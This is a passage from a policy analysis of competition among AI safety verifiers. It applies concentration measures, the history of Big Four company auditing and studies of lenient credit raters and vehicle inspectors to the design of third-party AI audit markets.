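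The **size of the developers** a verifier audits indicates how much is at stake if it does its job badly. In the example, only developers 1 and 2 spend more than $10 billion, the threshold for a very large developer, and W audits both. AI spending is a better measure of size than revenue. The FRONTIER Act includes affiliates' revenue in a developer's total, so under that measure Google's auditor would gain market share from Google's advertising sales. Neither measure reflects how thorough an audit was, so a tester that spent four days with a large developer's newest model would get the same credit as a firm that spent a year inside the company.

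Of the four, hours within each market come closest to measuring who does the work. If verifiers can't or won't report hours, engagements are a tolerable substitute, provided the reviewer sensibly divides developers that verifiers share. Fees are useful alongside either, but they shouldn't be the main unit because so much of the work is unpaid.

### The lowest score a small market can have

An HHI of 2,778 sounds high, but a market with six customers can't get anywhere near zero. If each developer hires one verifier, the most even arrangement possible is for every developer to hire a different one. With n developers, each verifier then has a share of 100/n per cent, and the HHI is:

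n × (100/n)² = 10,000/n

This gives 1,667 for six developers and 2,000 for five. If only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had to hire an IVO, the HHI for adequacy assessments could never fall below 2,500, even if a hundred organisations held licences.

The lowest possible HHI is higher when shares are measured by fees, because the developers' bills differ in size. Even if each of the six developers in the example had its own verifier, the HHI by fees would be 3,021. Developer 1 pays 42 per cent of all fees, so its verifier has at least that share.

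Readers need the floor to interpret the HHI. In the example, the HHI is 1,111 points above its floor when measured by engagements and 2,917 points above when measured by fees. Those gaps measure the concentration that comes from several developers choosing the same verifier. The rest comes from the small number of developers, which no policy on verifiers could change.

The government could also change the floor unintentionally. The Under Secretary would have the power to raise the revenue and spending thresholds that decide which developers the FRONTIER Act covers. If a higher threshold exempted developer 6 from its audit, Z would have no clients and the HHI by engagements would rise from 2,778 to 3,600, even though none of the remaining verifiers had won new work.

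### Why the merger threshold is a poor guide

People often judge whether an HHI is high by the merger guidelines of the FTC and the Justice Department, which review mergers in the United States. The 2023 edition treats a market as highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger between competitors is illegal if it would raise the HHI by more than 100 points and leave it above 1,800, though the companies can try to prove otherwise.

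That threshold still stands. Both agencies confirmed on 18 February 2025 that they would keep the 2023 guidelines, which many lawyers had expected the Trump administration to withdraw, according to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025). The FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued that rewriting guidelines is slow and expensive and that constant changes damage the agency's credibility. Law-firm commentary on the third quarter of 2026, published by Mondaq, still treats the 2023 edition as current.

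The threshold is a policy choice. In the 2010 edition, the presumption began at an HHI of 2,500 and an increase of 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A market with an HHI of 2,000 therefore moved above the threshold in 2023 without changing. The Congressional Research Service was also uncertain whether courts would follow the agencies in treating market structure as important in its own right.

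The HHI threshold for a highly concentrated market is poorly suited to AI verifiers. If five developers each used a different verifier, the HHI would be 2,000 and the market would count as highly concentrated, even though it was as spread out as possible. With six developers and six verifiers, the HHI would be 1,667, just below the threshold, but it would be absurd to call that market healthy and the first one unhealthy.

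The threshold doesn't work well for mergers in this market either. If two of those six verifiers merged, the HHI would rise by 556 to 2,222, which is enough to trigger the presumption. With seven developers or fewer and one verifier for each, any merger between two verifiers that have clients would trigger it, so the threshold can't help a regulator decide which mergers to worry about.

This can be misleading when a verifier is struggling. Suppose Z is about to close and Y offers to buy it. The merger would raise the HHI by engagements from 2,778 to 3,333. But if Z closed and its client went to Y, the HHI would also be 3,333, and if the client went to W, it would be 3,889. American law allows a defence in this situation if the companies show that the firm is likely to fail and has looked properly for a better buyer. The FTC pressed Fairfield Medical Center to search more widely, and Fairfield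 found Adena Health, which ran no hospital in the area. Similarly, if a firm with no AI audit business bought Z, the HHI would stay at 2,778.

The guidelines also focus mainly on harm from losing a competitor, such as higher prices or worse service. A government that relies on verifiers cares at least as much about two things the HHI doesn't measure: whether a developer can replace a bad verifier, and whether the regulator can remove it without serious disruption.

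### How many verifiers could a developer really hire?

Effective choice is the number of verifiers a developer could hire that have the skill, capacity and independence for the job. It has to be calculated separately for each developer.

In the example, suppose that W has 2,000 spare staff hours a year, X has 20,000, Y has 3,000 and Z has 5,000. X's parent company earns money by selling developer 1's software. Developer 1 also uses a complicated system to monitor its internal AI agents, and Z has nobody who could check it. Developers 1 and 5 would then have these options:

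| Verifier | Could it audit developer 1 (16,000 hours)? | Could it audit developer 5 (5,000 hours)? |
|---|---|---|
| W | Yes, it already does | No, too few spare hours |
| X | No, conflict of interest | Yes |
| Y | No, too few spare hours | Yes, it already does |
| Z | No, lacks the skill and the hours | Yes |
| **Effective choice** | **1** | **3** |

Developers 1 and 5 are in the same market, with the same four verifiers and the same HHI. Developer 5 could replace its auditor with either of two others. A regulator would most want to know that Developer 1 has no alternative to W, because it is the largest developer in the market.

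A reviewer should record why each verifier drops out, because the remedies differ. Y could hire more staff. X's parent could give up its sales contract, though it might prefer to give up auditing. Z has two problems and would have to solve both. If Z were a licensed IVO, it could subcontract the work it couldn't do, but the FRONTIER Act would hold the subcontractor to the same rules on qualifications and conflicts. The subcontractor's staff might also be working for another IVO, so the reviewer would have to avoid counting their hours twice.

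The independence rules also differ between the jobs. A compliance auditor is banned from having financial ties only with the developer it audits, whereas an IVO must show that it is independent of the whole AI industry. An investment in one AI company would therefore remove a compliance auditor from that company's list only, but could keep an IVO off every developer's list. If the government also banned an organisation from doing both jobs for the same client, a very large developer with two suitable verifiers would have to use both and have no spare.

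Effective choice is a limited measure because X's 20,000 spare hours make it an option for several developers, but it couldn't serve all of them at once. The reviewer should therefore also ask what would happen if W, the largest verifier, had to stop work. W's two clients need 30,000 hours between them, and the other three verifiers have only 28,000 to spare. Developer 2 could move to X if it had no conflict there, but Developer 1 would have no other verifier to move to.

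Estimating these figures in a real review would require judgement. A verifier that wants more business may exaggerate its capacity, and a developer that wants a later deadline may insist that nobody suitable is available. A verifier also has to be willing to do the work, and a non-profit that would have to find donors to pay for a large audit may not be. Even a rough figure for each developer would be more useful than a precise HHI for the whole market.

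### Why changes from year to year may be chance

In a market with only six customers, a sudden jump in the HHI may only mean that one of them changed its auditor, whereas in a market with thousands it usually reflects a larger change in the market. If the HHI by engagements is 2,778, a single switch could lower it to 2,222, if developer 4 left X for a newcomer, or raise it to 3,889, if developer 5 left Y for W.

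The effect on the HHI by fees depends on which developer switches verifiers. If developer 1 moved from W to X, the HHI would fall from 5,938 to 4,549. If developer 5 moved from Y to Z, it would rise by only 35 points, even though Y would have lost its only client.

Chance alone can make the market look concentrated and make its measured concentration change from year to year. Suppose that the four verifiers are equally good and that each developer picks one at random every year. One verifier would have at least half of the engagements in about 65 per cent of years. The HHI would average 3,750 and would reach 5,000 or more in 18 per cent of years. It would change from one year to the next about three times in four, by at least 556 points each time. A reader who saw it rise from 2,778 to 5,000 might easily blame a new rule or a dominant firm, even though the verifiers were still equally good.

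Real developers don't choose at random, and many will keep the same verifier for years because switching is inconvenient. That would make the HHI steadier but no more informative, since a lucky first year could give one verifier a lead that lasted a decade. Averaging several years would smooth out random switches but wouldn't remove that early lead. A reviewer would have to find out why developers stayed, including whether they had anyone else to hire, to distinguish a lucky early lead from market dominance.

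## What do studies of company auditing show about a market run by four firms?

Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), known as the Big Four, audit nearly all large listed companies in the United States and Britain. The law requires these companies to buy an audit, and they normally choose and pay the auditor themselves, as AI developers will under the Illinois law. Governments and economists have studied the Big Four for more than twenty years. They have shown clearly that large companies have very little choice of auditor, but have found it much harder to show that this makes audits worse or more expensive.

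### How eight firms became four

In the late 1980s, eight firms could audit a large multinational company. Two mergers in 1989 cut the number to six. Ernst & Whinney joined Arthur Young to form Ernst & Young, and Deloitte Haskins & Sells joined Touche Ross to form Deloitte & Touche. Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand merged in 1998, leaving five firms, and the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 left four.

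Partners from the merging firms explained why they merged in interviews for GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study that Congress ordered after Andersen's collapse. Their clients were expanding abroad and wanted an auditor with offices in the same countries. Ernst & Whinney, for example, had a network around the Pacific that Arthur Young lacked. The firms also needed money for computers and training, but as partnerships they couldn't sell shares to raise it. Merging gave them a larger pool of partners' capital. Some also wanted to keep up with their growing rivals. Deloitte Haskins & Sells and Touche Ross, the seventh and eighth largest firms in the country, became the third largest when they merged.

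The Justice Department reviewed the 1998 merger and allowed it. Ernst & Young and KPMG planned to merge in the same period, but gave up after the department objected that there were already too few firms able to audit the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies. If they had merged, Andersen's collapse would have left three large firms.

The number of firms fell from five to four as a side effect of a criminal case. Andersen had audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt after misreporting its profits. On 7 March 2002 a federal grand jury indicted Andersen for destroying evidence about Enron. Many clients left before the verdict, and partners and staff left in large numbers. A convicted felon can't practise before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, so a conviction would have ended most of Andersen's audit work anyway. The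 Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but the firm had already collapsed. GAO could not establish whether the prosecutors had consulted the Justice Department's own competition lawyers before bringing the case.

### Where Andersen's clients went

Andersen had about 2,400 listed clients in the United States when the grand jury indicted it. GAO traced 1,085 that changed auditors between October 2001 and December 2002. The Big Four took 938 of them, and 52 smaller firms shared the other 147.

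| Client's assets | Clients traced | Moved to one of the Big Four | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $5 billion | 86 | 85 | 99% |
| $1 billion to $5 billion | 185 | 180 | 97% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 116 | 111 | 96% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 317 | 291 | 92% |
| Less than $100 million | 381 | 271 | 71% |

Only one of the 86 largest clients, the telecoms company Global Crossing, chose a smaller firm. This was probably the best chance smaller auditors ever had to win large clients, since hundreds of companies needed a new auditor at the same time and one of the large audit firms had disappeared.

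The figures also show why it matters whether gains are measured in clients or in assets. Ernst & Young gained the most clients, with average assets of $1.5 billion, while PwC gained the fewest, 159, with average assets of $3.9 billion.

The remaining firms each had thousands of partners and tens of thousands of employees around the world, so they could absorb most of Andersen's work quickly. The change caused some difficulty, and the SEC gave Andersen's clients extra time to file their audited accounts, but large companies did find new auditors.

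### What GAO found in 2003

Congress asked GAO why the firms had merged and how the mergers had affected choice, fees, the quality and independence of audits, and companies' ability to raise money. GAO analysed public data and interviewed regulators, academics and 20 chairs of audit committees, the groups of board members who oversee a company's auditor. It also surveyed a random sample of 250 Fortune 1000 companies and the 97 largest audit firms. By the time of the report, 148 of the companies and 47 of the audit firms had replied.

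The four largest firms' share of the market, measured by the sales of the companies they audited, rose from 63 per cent in 1988 to 71 per cent in 1997 and 99 per cent in 2002. Little of this gain came from smaller auditors, because the next four firms already had another 35 per cent in 1988, which brought the top eight to 98 per cent. Large companies had always used the top group, and the number of firms in that group fell from eight to four. The HHI reached 2,566 in 2002, close to the 2,500 that four equal firms would produce.

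Of the companies that answered the surveys, 88 per cent would not consider an auditor outside the Big Four, and 94 per cent said they would have three or fewer alternatives if they switched. Still, only 42 per cent said they had too few options. When asked about ways to increase choice, most of those who answered preferred to leave it to the market.

Some companies had fewer than three real alternatives. PwC and Ernst & Young audited the six largest listed petroleum companies, so between them they audited 95 per cent of the industry's assets. GAO described a hypothetical oil company that used one of the Big Four as its auditor and another to run its internal audit. Independence rules would stop the second firm from taking over as auditor. If a third was interested only in smaller oil companies, the company would have one firm left to approach, and that firm would probably know it was the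 only alternative.

The evidence on fees was weaker. GAO relied mainly on two academic studies, and fees fell after the 1989 mergers in both. Menon and Williams found that the average fee in a small sample of companies dropped from $3.4 million in 1989 to $2.8 million in 1997, adjusted for inflation. Ivancevich and Zardkoohi had no direct fee data, so they divided each audit firm's revenue by the assets it audited, and this measure also fell between 1989 and 1996.

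Some experts told GAO, however, that the firms had sold audits at a loss to win more profitable consulting work from the same clients, so low fees were not necessarily a sign of healthy competition. Consulting grew from 11 per cent of the largest firms' revenue in 1975 to 45 per cent in 1998. An auditor that hopes to sell a client other services has a reason to keep that client happy, and a low fee may be a sign of this conflict of interest.

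GAO also tested whether four firms could dominate a market where clients cared only about price. In a simple economic model of such a market, the Big Four audited 64 per cent of the companies in GAO's sample, compared with 62.2 per cent in reality. Among companies with assets above $250 million, they audited 96.3 per cent in the model and 97 per cent in reality. High concentration therefore doesn't prove that price competition has failed. But other causes could produce the same shares, so the match doesn't prove that the real firms compete on price.

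GAO found no evidence so far of damage to competition, but added that the new rules on auditors and the loss of Andersen made past behaviour a poor guide to the future.

### Why GAO advised no action in 2008

GAO returned to the subject on its own initiative in *Audits of Public Companies* (2008). This time it surveyed companies of all sizes and received 406 usable replies from a sample of 595. It also surveyed all 434 American accounting firms outside the Big Four that audited at least one listed company, and 58 per cent responded. It interviewed the Big Four.

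The market had split in two. The Big Four's share of small clients had halved in four years, while their share of the largest had not moved:

| Client's yearly revenue | Big Four share of clients, 2002 | Big Four share of clients, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 million | 44% | 22% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 90% | 71% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 95% | 92% |
| More than $1 billion | 98% | 98% |

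After Andersen's collapse and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required more audit work, the Big Four were short of staff. They resigned from some small clients and quoted others prices they wouldn't pay. Smaller auditors picked up the business. Competition improved in this part of the market, which the Big Four were willing to give up, and the HHI for the smallest clients fell from 1,400 to about 800.

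The clients the Big Four lost paid little, so the firms' share of all audit fees fell only from 96 per cent in 2002 to 94 per cent in 2006. A single figure for the whole market would not have shown the loss of these clients.

In 2007, 57 per cent of large companies said they had too few auditors to choose from, up from just over 40 per cent in the earlier survey. None was likely to hire a small firm, and 86 per cent were unlikely to hire even a midsize one. Ninety-six per cent also bought other services from at least one of the Big Four, which could rule that firm out as auditor. A few companies deliberately kept one of the four free of such work so that they could switch to it. Only 102 large companies changed auditor between January 2003 and June 2007. Of the 95 that left a Big Four firm, 88 moved to another Big Four firm.

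Between 2000 and 2006, the median audit fee as a share of the client's assets almost tripled for companies with revenue above $1 billion and more than quadrupled for those with revenue below $100 million. To test whether concentration was responsible, GAO used a statistical model to compare fees across industries with more and less concentrated audit markets. The model controlled for the client's size, changes of auditor, the time of year when its accounts were due and several other factors.

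In general, clients in industries with more concentrated audit markets did not pay more. GAO found a small effect for the largest companies, which paid about half a per cent more where their industry's HHI was 10 per cent above average. The audit of internal controls that Sarbanes-Oxley introduced raised fees by roughly 45 per cent. On a $3 million bill, the extra concentration would add $15,000 and the extra audit work $1.35 million. Consistent with this, fees rose fastest among small companies, whose audit market was becoming less concentrated.

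Auditors that dominated an industry charged a premium. But small clients, which had many other auditors to choose from, paid a similar premium, so GAO thought the premium probably reflected expertise.

These results are only partly reassuring. The model couldn't show what fees would have been with eight firms, or what they would be with three, because the same four firms served the large companies in every industry. It could only compare different ways of dividing the work among those four. GAO said it could not determine whether fees were competitive overall. It also simulated the loss of the smallest Big Four firm, assuming its clients would spread out as Andersen's had. In that simulation, the HHI for the whole market rose from 2,300 to about 3,000.

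GAO nevertheless found "no compelling need to take action". It had little evidence of serious harm, and every proposed remedy had a serious drawback. Breaking up the Big Four might produce firms too small to audit a multinational well. Capping by law the damages that auditors pay would make another firm's collapse less likely, but would give auditors less reason to be careful. Helping smaller firms to grow would achieve little because over 70 per cent of them didn't want large listed clients.

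GAO's evidence on audit quality is somewhat suspect. Most of the people who commented on quality said that audits had improved, but many of them worked for the companies being audited. Audits exist largely to protect investors from those companies, so a company's satisfaction could mean either that its auditor is good or that its auditor is undemanding.

### What Britain tried to change

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) studied a very similar market a decade later and recommended major reform. Its *Statutory audit services market study* (2019) followed the failures of the retailer BHS and the construction company Carillion, which had raised doubts about their auditors. The study mainly covered the FTSE 350, the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange by market value.

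Britain had already tried to make these companies consider other auditors by requiring them to invite bids for the audit at least every ten years and to change auditor at least every twenty. The CMA counted at least 250 of these tenders held between January 2013 and October 2018, about three quarters of which led to a new auditor. An earlier study had counted 52 tenders held from 2007 to 2011.

In 92 per cent of the switches, the company moved from one Big Four firm to another. Only five companies left a Big Four firm for a smaller rival. The Big Four's share of FTSE 350 audits rose from 95 per cent in 2011 to 97 per cent in 2017, and by 2018 they received more than 99 per cent of the fees.

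Compulsory switching had even reduced choice in some cases. A company that thinks only four firms can do the work has three left when the law excludes its current auditor, and a consulting contract may exclude another. About a quarter of the tenders had fewer than three bidders. Smaller firms bid in fewer than a fifth, sometimes because companies had not invited them and sometimes because the firms declined.

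The CMA's most worrying evidence concerned KPMG. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, regularly inspects and grades a sample of audits. In each of three years up to 2017/18, it graded only 50 to 65 per cent of the KPMG audits it inspected in the FTSE 350 as good or needing limited improvement, while the other three firms generally scored 80 to 90 per cent. KPMG kept about a fifth of FTSE 350 audit fees from 2011 to 2017, and its share rose to a quarter in 2018. The CMA thought a firm with poor results would have been more likely to lose clients if they had had more choice. That is plausible, though three years is a short time in a market where many companies hold a tender only once a decade.

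The CMA wanted a law requiring most FTSE 350 companies to hire two auditors, at least one of them from outside the Big Four. Both would be liable for the audit. Smaller firms would gain experience with large clients, and companies would eventually have more firms to choose from. The largest and most complex companies would be exempt at first, as would any company that hired a smaller firm as its only auditor.

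Each of the Big Four would also have to run its audit practice separately from its consulting business. The audit side would stay within the same firm but have its own chief executive, board and accounts, according to Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2019). If this didn't work, the government could consider breaking the firms up completely. The other recommendations were closer supervision of audit committees and a review after five years. That review would also consider whether someone other than the company should appoint its auditor, according to Accounting Today.

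The government opened a consultation on these proposals in July 2019. The Financial Reporting Council then agreed principles with the Big Four for separating their audit practices, which didn't require a new law. The other main remedy, compulsory joint audits, needed one. Ministers later preferred a milder version, in which a smaller firm would audit part of a large company's group, but Parliament had not passed a law to require it by the start of 2026.

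GAO and the CMA gave opposite advice about markets that looked similar, which suggests that how much proof a government demands can matter as much as what its reviewers find. GAO wanted evidence that concentration was causing harm and didn't find enough. The CMA had inspection results showing that too many audits were poor, and it believed more choice would help improve them, though it couldn't prove the connection.

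### Does concentration make audits worse?

Academic research hasn't settled the question. A widely cited definition of audit quality is the probability that an auditor will both find a problem in the accounts and report it. Nobody can observe that probability directly, so researchers look for signs of bad audits. Three of the studies the CMA listed reached different conclusions.

Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012), in *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management*, studied American companies that may have adjusted their accounts to meet analysts' profit forecasts. Accounting rules leave room for judgement, for example about how many customers will fail to pay, so a company slightly short of its forecast can choose a convenient estimate unless a strict auditor objects. The researchers found more of this behaviour in cities where the audit market was more concentrated,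 which suggests that concentration made auditors more tolerant of it.

Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013) found nearly the opposite in *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?* They also compared American cities, but counted restatements, in which a company has to correct accounts it has already published. Restatements were more common where auditors faced more competition. This may be because a company with many auditors nearby can more credibly threaten to leave a strict one.

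Francis, Michas and Seavey (2013) compared 42 countries in *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?* They measured the Big Four's combined market share separately from how evenly the four firms divided it, whereas a single concentration figure combines the two. The Big Four's clients reported more reliable profits where the firms' combined share was larger, but less reliable profits where one or two of the firms had larger shares than the others. A market split evenly among four large firms may therefore be safer than one with the same four firms and a clear leader.

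The studies disagree partly because they measure different failures. Some look at accounting estimates that suit the company, which may be legal. Others count restatements, which occur only when the accounts were wrong and someone found the error. A city with few restatements may therefore have excellent auditors, or auditors who are bad at finding old mistakes.

The effect of concentration on audit fees is also hard to separate from the effect of client size. In 2006 the median audit fee was about $111,000 for American companies with revenue below $100 million and $3.2 million for those above $1 billion. The audit market for the larger companies was also much more concentrated. But the obvious reason for the difference in fees is that a multinational takes longer to audit than a small local company, so the difference doesn't show that concentration raised fees. Researchers can adjust for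 revenue or assets, but neither fully measures how complicated a company is.

Location causes a similar problem. Suppose one city has 200 small listed companies and another has the headquarters of five multinationals. The second city's audit market will be more concentrated, since five clients can't hire more than five lead auditors. Its companies may also have larger accounting departments that make fewer mistakes. If restatements are rarer there, the auditors may not be the main reason.

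The Big Four also dominate the market for large clients everywhere, so researchers can't compare cities that have four capable auditors with otherwise similar cities that have ten. They can only compare how the work is divided among the four. The research is therefore better evidence on whether one of the Big Four should be allowed to outgrow the others than on whether four firms are enough.

### What clients would lose if one of the four disappeared

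In *Competition in the Audit Market*, Gerakos and Syverson (2015) used American companies' choices of auditor and the fees they paid to estimate how much each company valued having a particular audit firm available. They then removed one of the Big Four from their model and calculated how much worse off clients would be.

Suppose a company pays its auditor $3 million, and the next best firm would have to charge $400,000 less to win the job. If the first auditor closed, the company would lose $400,000 in value even if the second charged the same fee, because the second suits it less well. If the remaining firms then used their stronger position to raise fees by 5 per cent, the company would lose another $150,000.

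Gerakos and Syverson estimated these two losses separately for the whole market and found that both would be substantial. Their estimates are more informative than the HHI, which would rise by the same amount whether clients regarded the remaining auditors as perfect substitutes or as barely adequate. Separating the losses also helps explain why GAO could find little effect of concentration on fees while many companies complained about choice, since a company can pay a fair price and still be unable to hire the firm it prefers.

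However, the method counts whatever clients value in an auditor. If a company likes its auditor because the auditor asks few questions, the model treats losing that auditor as a harm, even though investors might be better off. The same objection would apply to an estimate of what AI developers would lose if a verifier closed.

### What carries over to AI verification

Reviewers of the AI market could copy GAO's surveys almost directly. GAO learned more by asking clients which auditors they would really consider than from the list of hundreds of American firms that audit listed companies. There are so few frontier developers that reviewers could interview all of them rather than a sample, along with every verifier and the staff who choose verifiers, and compare the answers. They should also ask governments and outside experts about quality, since developers have the same reason as listed companies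 to be pleased with an undemanding auditor.

GAO's statistical work would be much harder to repeat for AI auditors. GAO could separate the effects of concentration from those of client size and new rules because thousands of companies buy an audit every year, and nobody could do that with six developers. Counting failures wouldn't help much either. Companies restate their accounts often enough for researchers to compare one city with another, but the AI laws are mainly concerned with catastrophes that may never have happened, so a verifier could do poor work for years without a disaster revealing it.

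A better test would be to inspect the verifiers' work, as the Financial Reporting Council does with company audits. But its inspectors can compare an audit with detailed standards that the profession has developed over decades. AI verification has no equivalent yet, and under the FRONTIER Act each IVO would propose its own benchmarks. An inspector could check whether an IVO had followed its plan, but would find it harder to judge whether one IVO's work was better than another's.

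The lack of common standards would also make the loss of a verifier more disruptive. Andersen's clients moved to firms that applied the same accounting rules. A developer that changed its IVO might face different tests, which would make the new results hard to compare with the old ones. The remaining verifiers would also have far fewer people to spare than the Big Four had in 2002. METR, for example, has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

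New AI verifiers will also have fewer small clients to learn from than accounting firms do. In 2006 smaller accounting firms audited almost 80 per cent of listed companies with revenue below $100 million, but even that experience rarely led to work for the largest companies. The Illinois law and the two bills in Congress and New York apply only to large developers. A new verifier could test less advanced systems for other customers, but its first compulsory audit would be of one of the world's biggest AI companies.

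Britain's experience suggests a risk in requiring developers to change verifier every few years. Such a rule might prevent developers and verifiers from becoming too close, but a developer with only two suitable verifiers would have no choice about which one to use next. Before writing the rule, the government would need to know how many suitable verifiers each developer has.

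## Does more competition make verifiers more lenient?

More competition can make verifiers more lenient when the party being inspected chooses and pays the inspector. Studies of company audits disagree about this, but studies of credit ratings and vehicle inspections have found that raters and inspectors gave more favorable results once they had more rivals. A field experiment in India found that auditors became much more honest when someone other than the company being audited chose them, paid them and checked their work.

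### Why a rival can soften a verifier's findings

Suppose a verifier concludes that a developer broke a promise in its safety framework, and the developer disagrees. The developer has to live with the finding if no other verifier could do the job, but if three others could, it can switch to one of them. The verifier knows this while writing the report. Even without a bribe or a threat, it might accept a weak explanation, run a narrower test or describe a serious breach as minor. A new verifier is under even more pressure, because it has no clients yet and being easy to work with is one way to win some.

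The opposing argument is that leniency is bad for business in the long run, because a verifier's approval is only worth having if other people trust it. A verifier that approves everything may lose that trust and be sued when something goes wrong. It may also have its licence revoked, and would then lose every client at once.

A simple model shows when each argument holds. A verifier has k clients, all worth the same. If it writes a strict report, the client leaves with probability d. If it writes a soft one, the client stays, but with probability q the government finds out and revokes the licence. On average, a strict report costs the verifier d clients and a soft one costs it q × k. A verifier that cares only about keeping clients will therefore go soft when:

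d > q × k

More competition can make verifiers more lenient because clients can leave more easily and each verifier has fewer clients to lose. Suppose two verifiers share six developers equally, a client leaves 20 per cent of the time after a strict report, and the government catches 10 per cent of soft reports. If a verifier loses all its clients when it is caught, a strict report loses it 0.2 clients on average and a soft one 0.3, so it does better to be honest. With six verifiers, each has only one client. If the wider choice also raises the chance that a client leaves after a strict report to 50 per cent, a strict report loses the verifier 0.5 clients on average and a soft one only 0.1. The government would then have to catch more than half of all soft reports to make honesty the better choice again.

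The model leaves out court damages, which would make lenient reports more costly, and the new clients that a reputation can attract. Reputation can push verifiers toward strictness or leniency. An insurer wants a verifier that finds problems, so a developer looking for cheaper insurance has a reason to hire a strict one, but a developer that only needs a report to satisfy the law does not. Reputation also discourages leniency more effectively when mistakes come to light quickly, which they may not in AI verification.

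### Credit ratings after Fitch's expansion

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Borrowers pay for the ratings, and investors use them for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

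Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. In real estate its average market share rose from 17 per cent in 1995–2000 to 42 per cent in 2001–2006, but in one group of transport industries it rose only from 12 to 15 per cent. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to test how Moody's and S&P responded to a new rival.

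Where Fitch gained market share, the older agencies' ratings moved closer to AAA, the top grade. Their ratings also became a poorer guide to bond yields (the returns investors demand for holding a bond), and S&P's ratings predicted company defaults less accurately. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies with a speculative rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a safer, investment-grade rating. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely, so the two categories gave investors much less information.

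Fitch might have grown fastest in industries whose ratings were going to change anyway. But Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's market share didn't follow an industry's borrowing or profits. Accounting figures also predicted default just as well where Fitch had a large share, so these industries weren't harder to judge. Cause and effect are still difficult to separate with this kind of data. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) tests the idea that competition inflates ratings against the view that agencies won't sacrifice their reputations.

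Simple shopping probably can't explain the change. Moody's and S&P also rated more than 99.95 per cent of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated, so few borrowers can have replaced the older agencies with Fitch. Becker and Milbourn's findings fit a different explanation, in which an agency that expects lower future profits has less reason to protect its reputation. If that is right, competition could make AI verifiers less careful even if developers rarely switched verifiers.

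The effect may also depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers government ratings from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, another agency, gained share, even though DBRS itself seems to have been fairly lenient. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

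### Vehicle emissions tests in New York and Chile

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state sets the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less. Most also repair cars, and a regular customer can be worth thousands of dollars a year. Failing a car made its owner 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Only 7 per cent of cars fail, so each extra competitor turned slightly more than one in every hundred failures into a pass.

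Some of the comparisons point clearly to leniency. Stations that tested only their owners' fleets, such as police cars, had no customers to lose and didn't become more lenient when other stations were nearby. The effect of competition was concentrated in cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and almost vanished in newer ones.

Each extra competitor made stations in their first year more lenient by about four times as much as it did established ones. But new stations with no competitors nearby were stricter than established ones. On these estimates, a new station would be more lenient than an established one only if it had at least five competitors nearby. New verifiers may therefore be a problem mainly when they face many competitors.

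The effect in New York may be small because the market already had many inspection firms. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, a working paper by Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms can inspect cars in each area. About half of the areas had only one firm. Using 15 million inspections of older cars, it found that when a new firm entered, existing firms' pass rates rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For emissions alone, the pass rate rose from 90 to about 95 per cent, so the firms failed about half as many polluting cars. Air pollution in the affected areas rose by about 20 per cent.

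The first rival increased leniency far more than later ones did. When the researchers applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competing firms, they found almost no effect, even though other evidence clearly showed cheating in Chile. Pass rates had begun to rise at least six months before the new firms opened, which suggests that existing firms were already building a reputation for easy passes.

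The law determines how many cars need a test, so a lenient inspection firm could win extra customers only from its rivals, and the firms gained nothing as a group. AI verifiers would be in a similar position if the law required a fixed number of developers to hire them.

The Chilean result is especially relevant to AI because a developer may have only one suitable verifier at first, and the arrival of a second could affect verifiers' honesty more than the arrival of a fifth. But the comparison is limited because a driver usually just wants the car to pass, while an AI company's executives may want to know whether their model is dangerous.

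### What happened when Gujarat changed the rules

In Gujarat, a state in western India, factories likely to cause heavy pollution need a yearly environmental audit, and they normally choose and pay the auditor. An audit firm could lose its certificate for filing a false report, and it couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, a factory could buy a report for as little as $200. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, often less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so auditors were probably making up some of the readings.

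Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 factories, about half of which they randomly selected for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
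- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. Factories responded by polluting less, and those that had polluted most made the largest reductions.

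In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from choosing better auditors.

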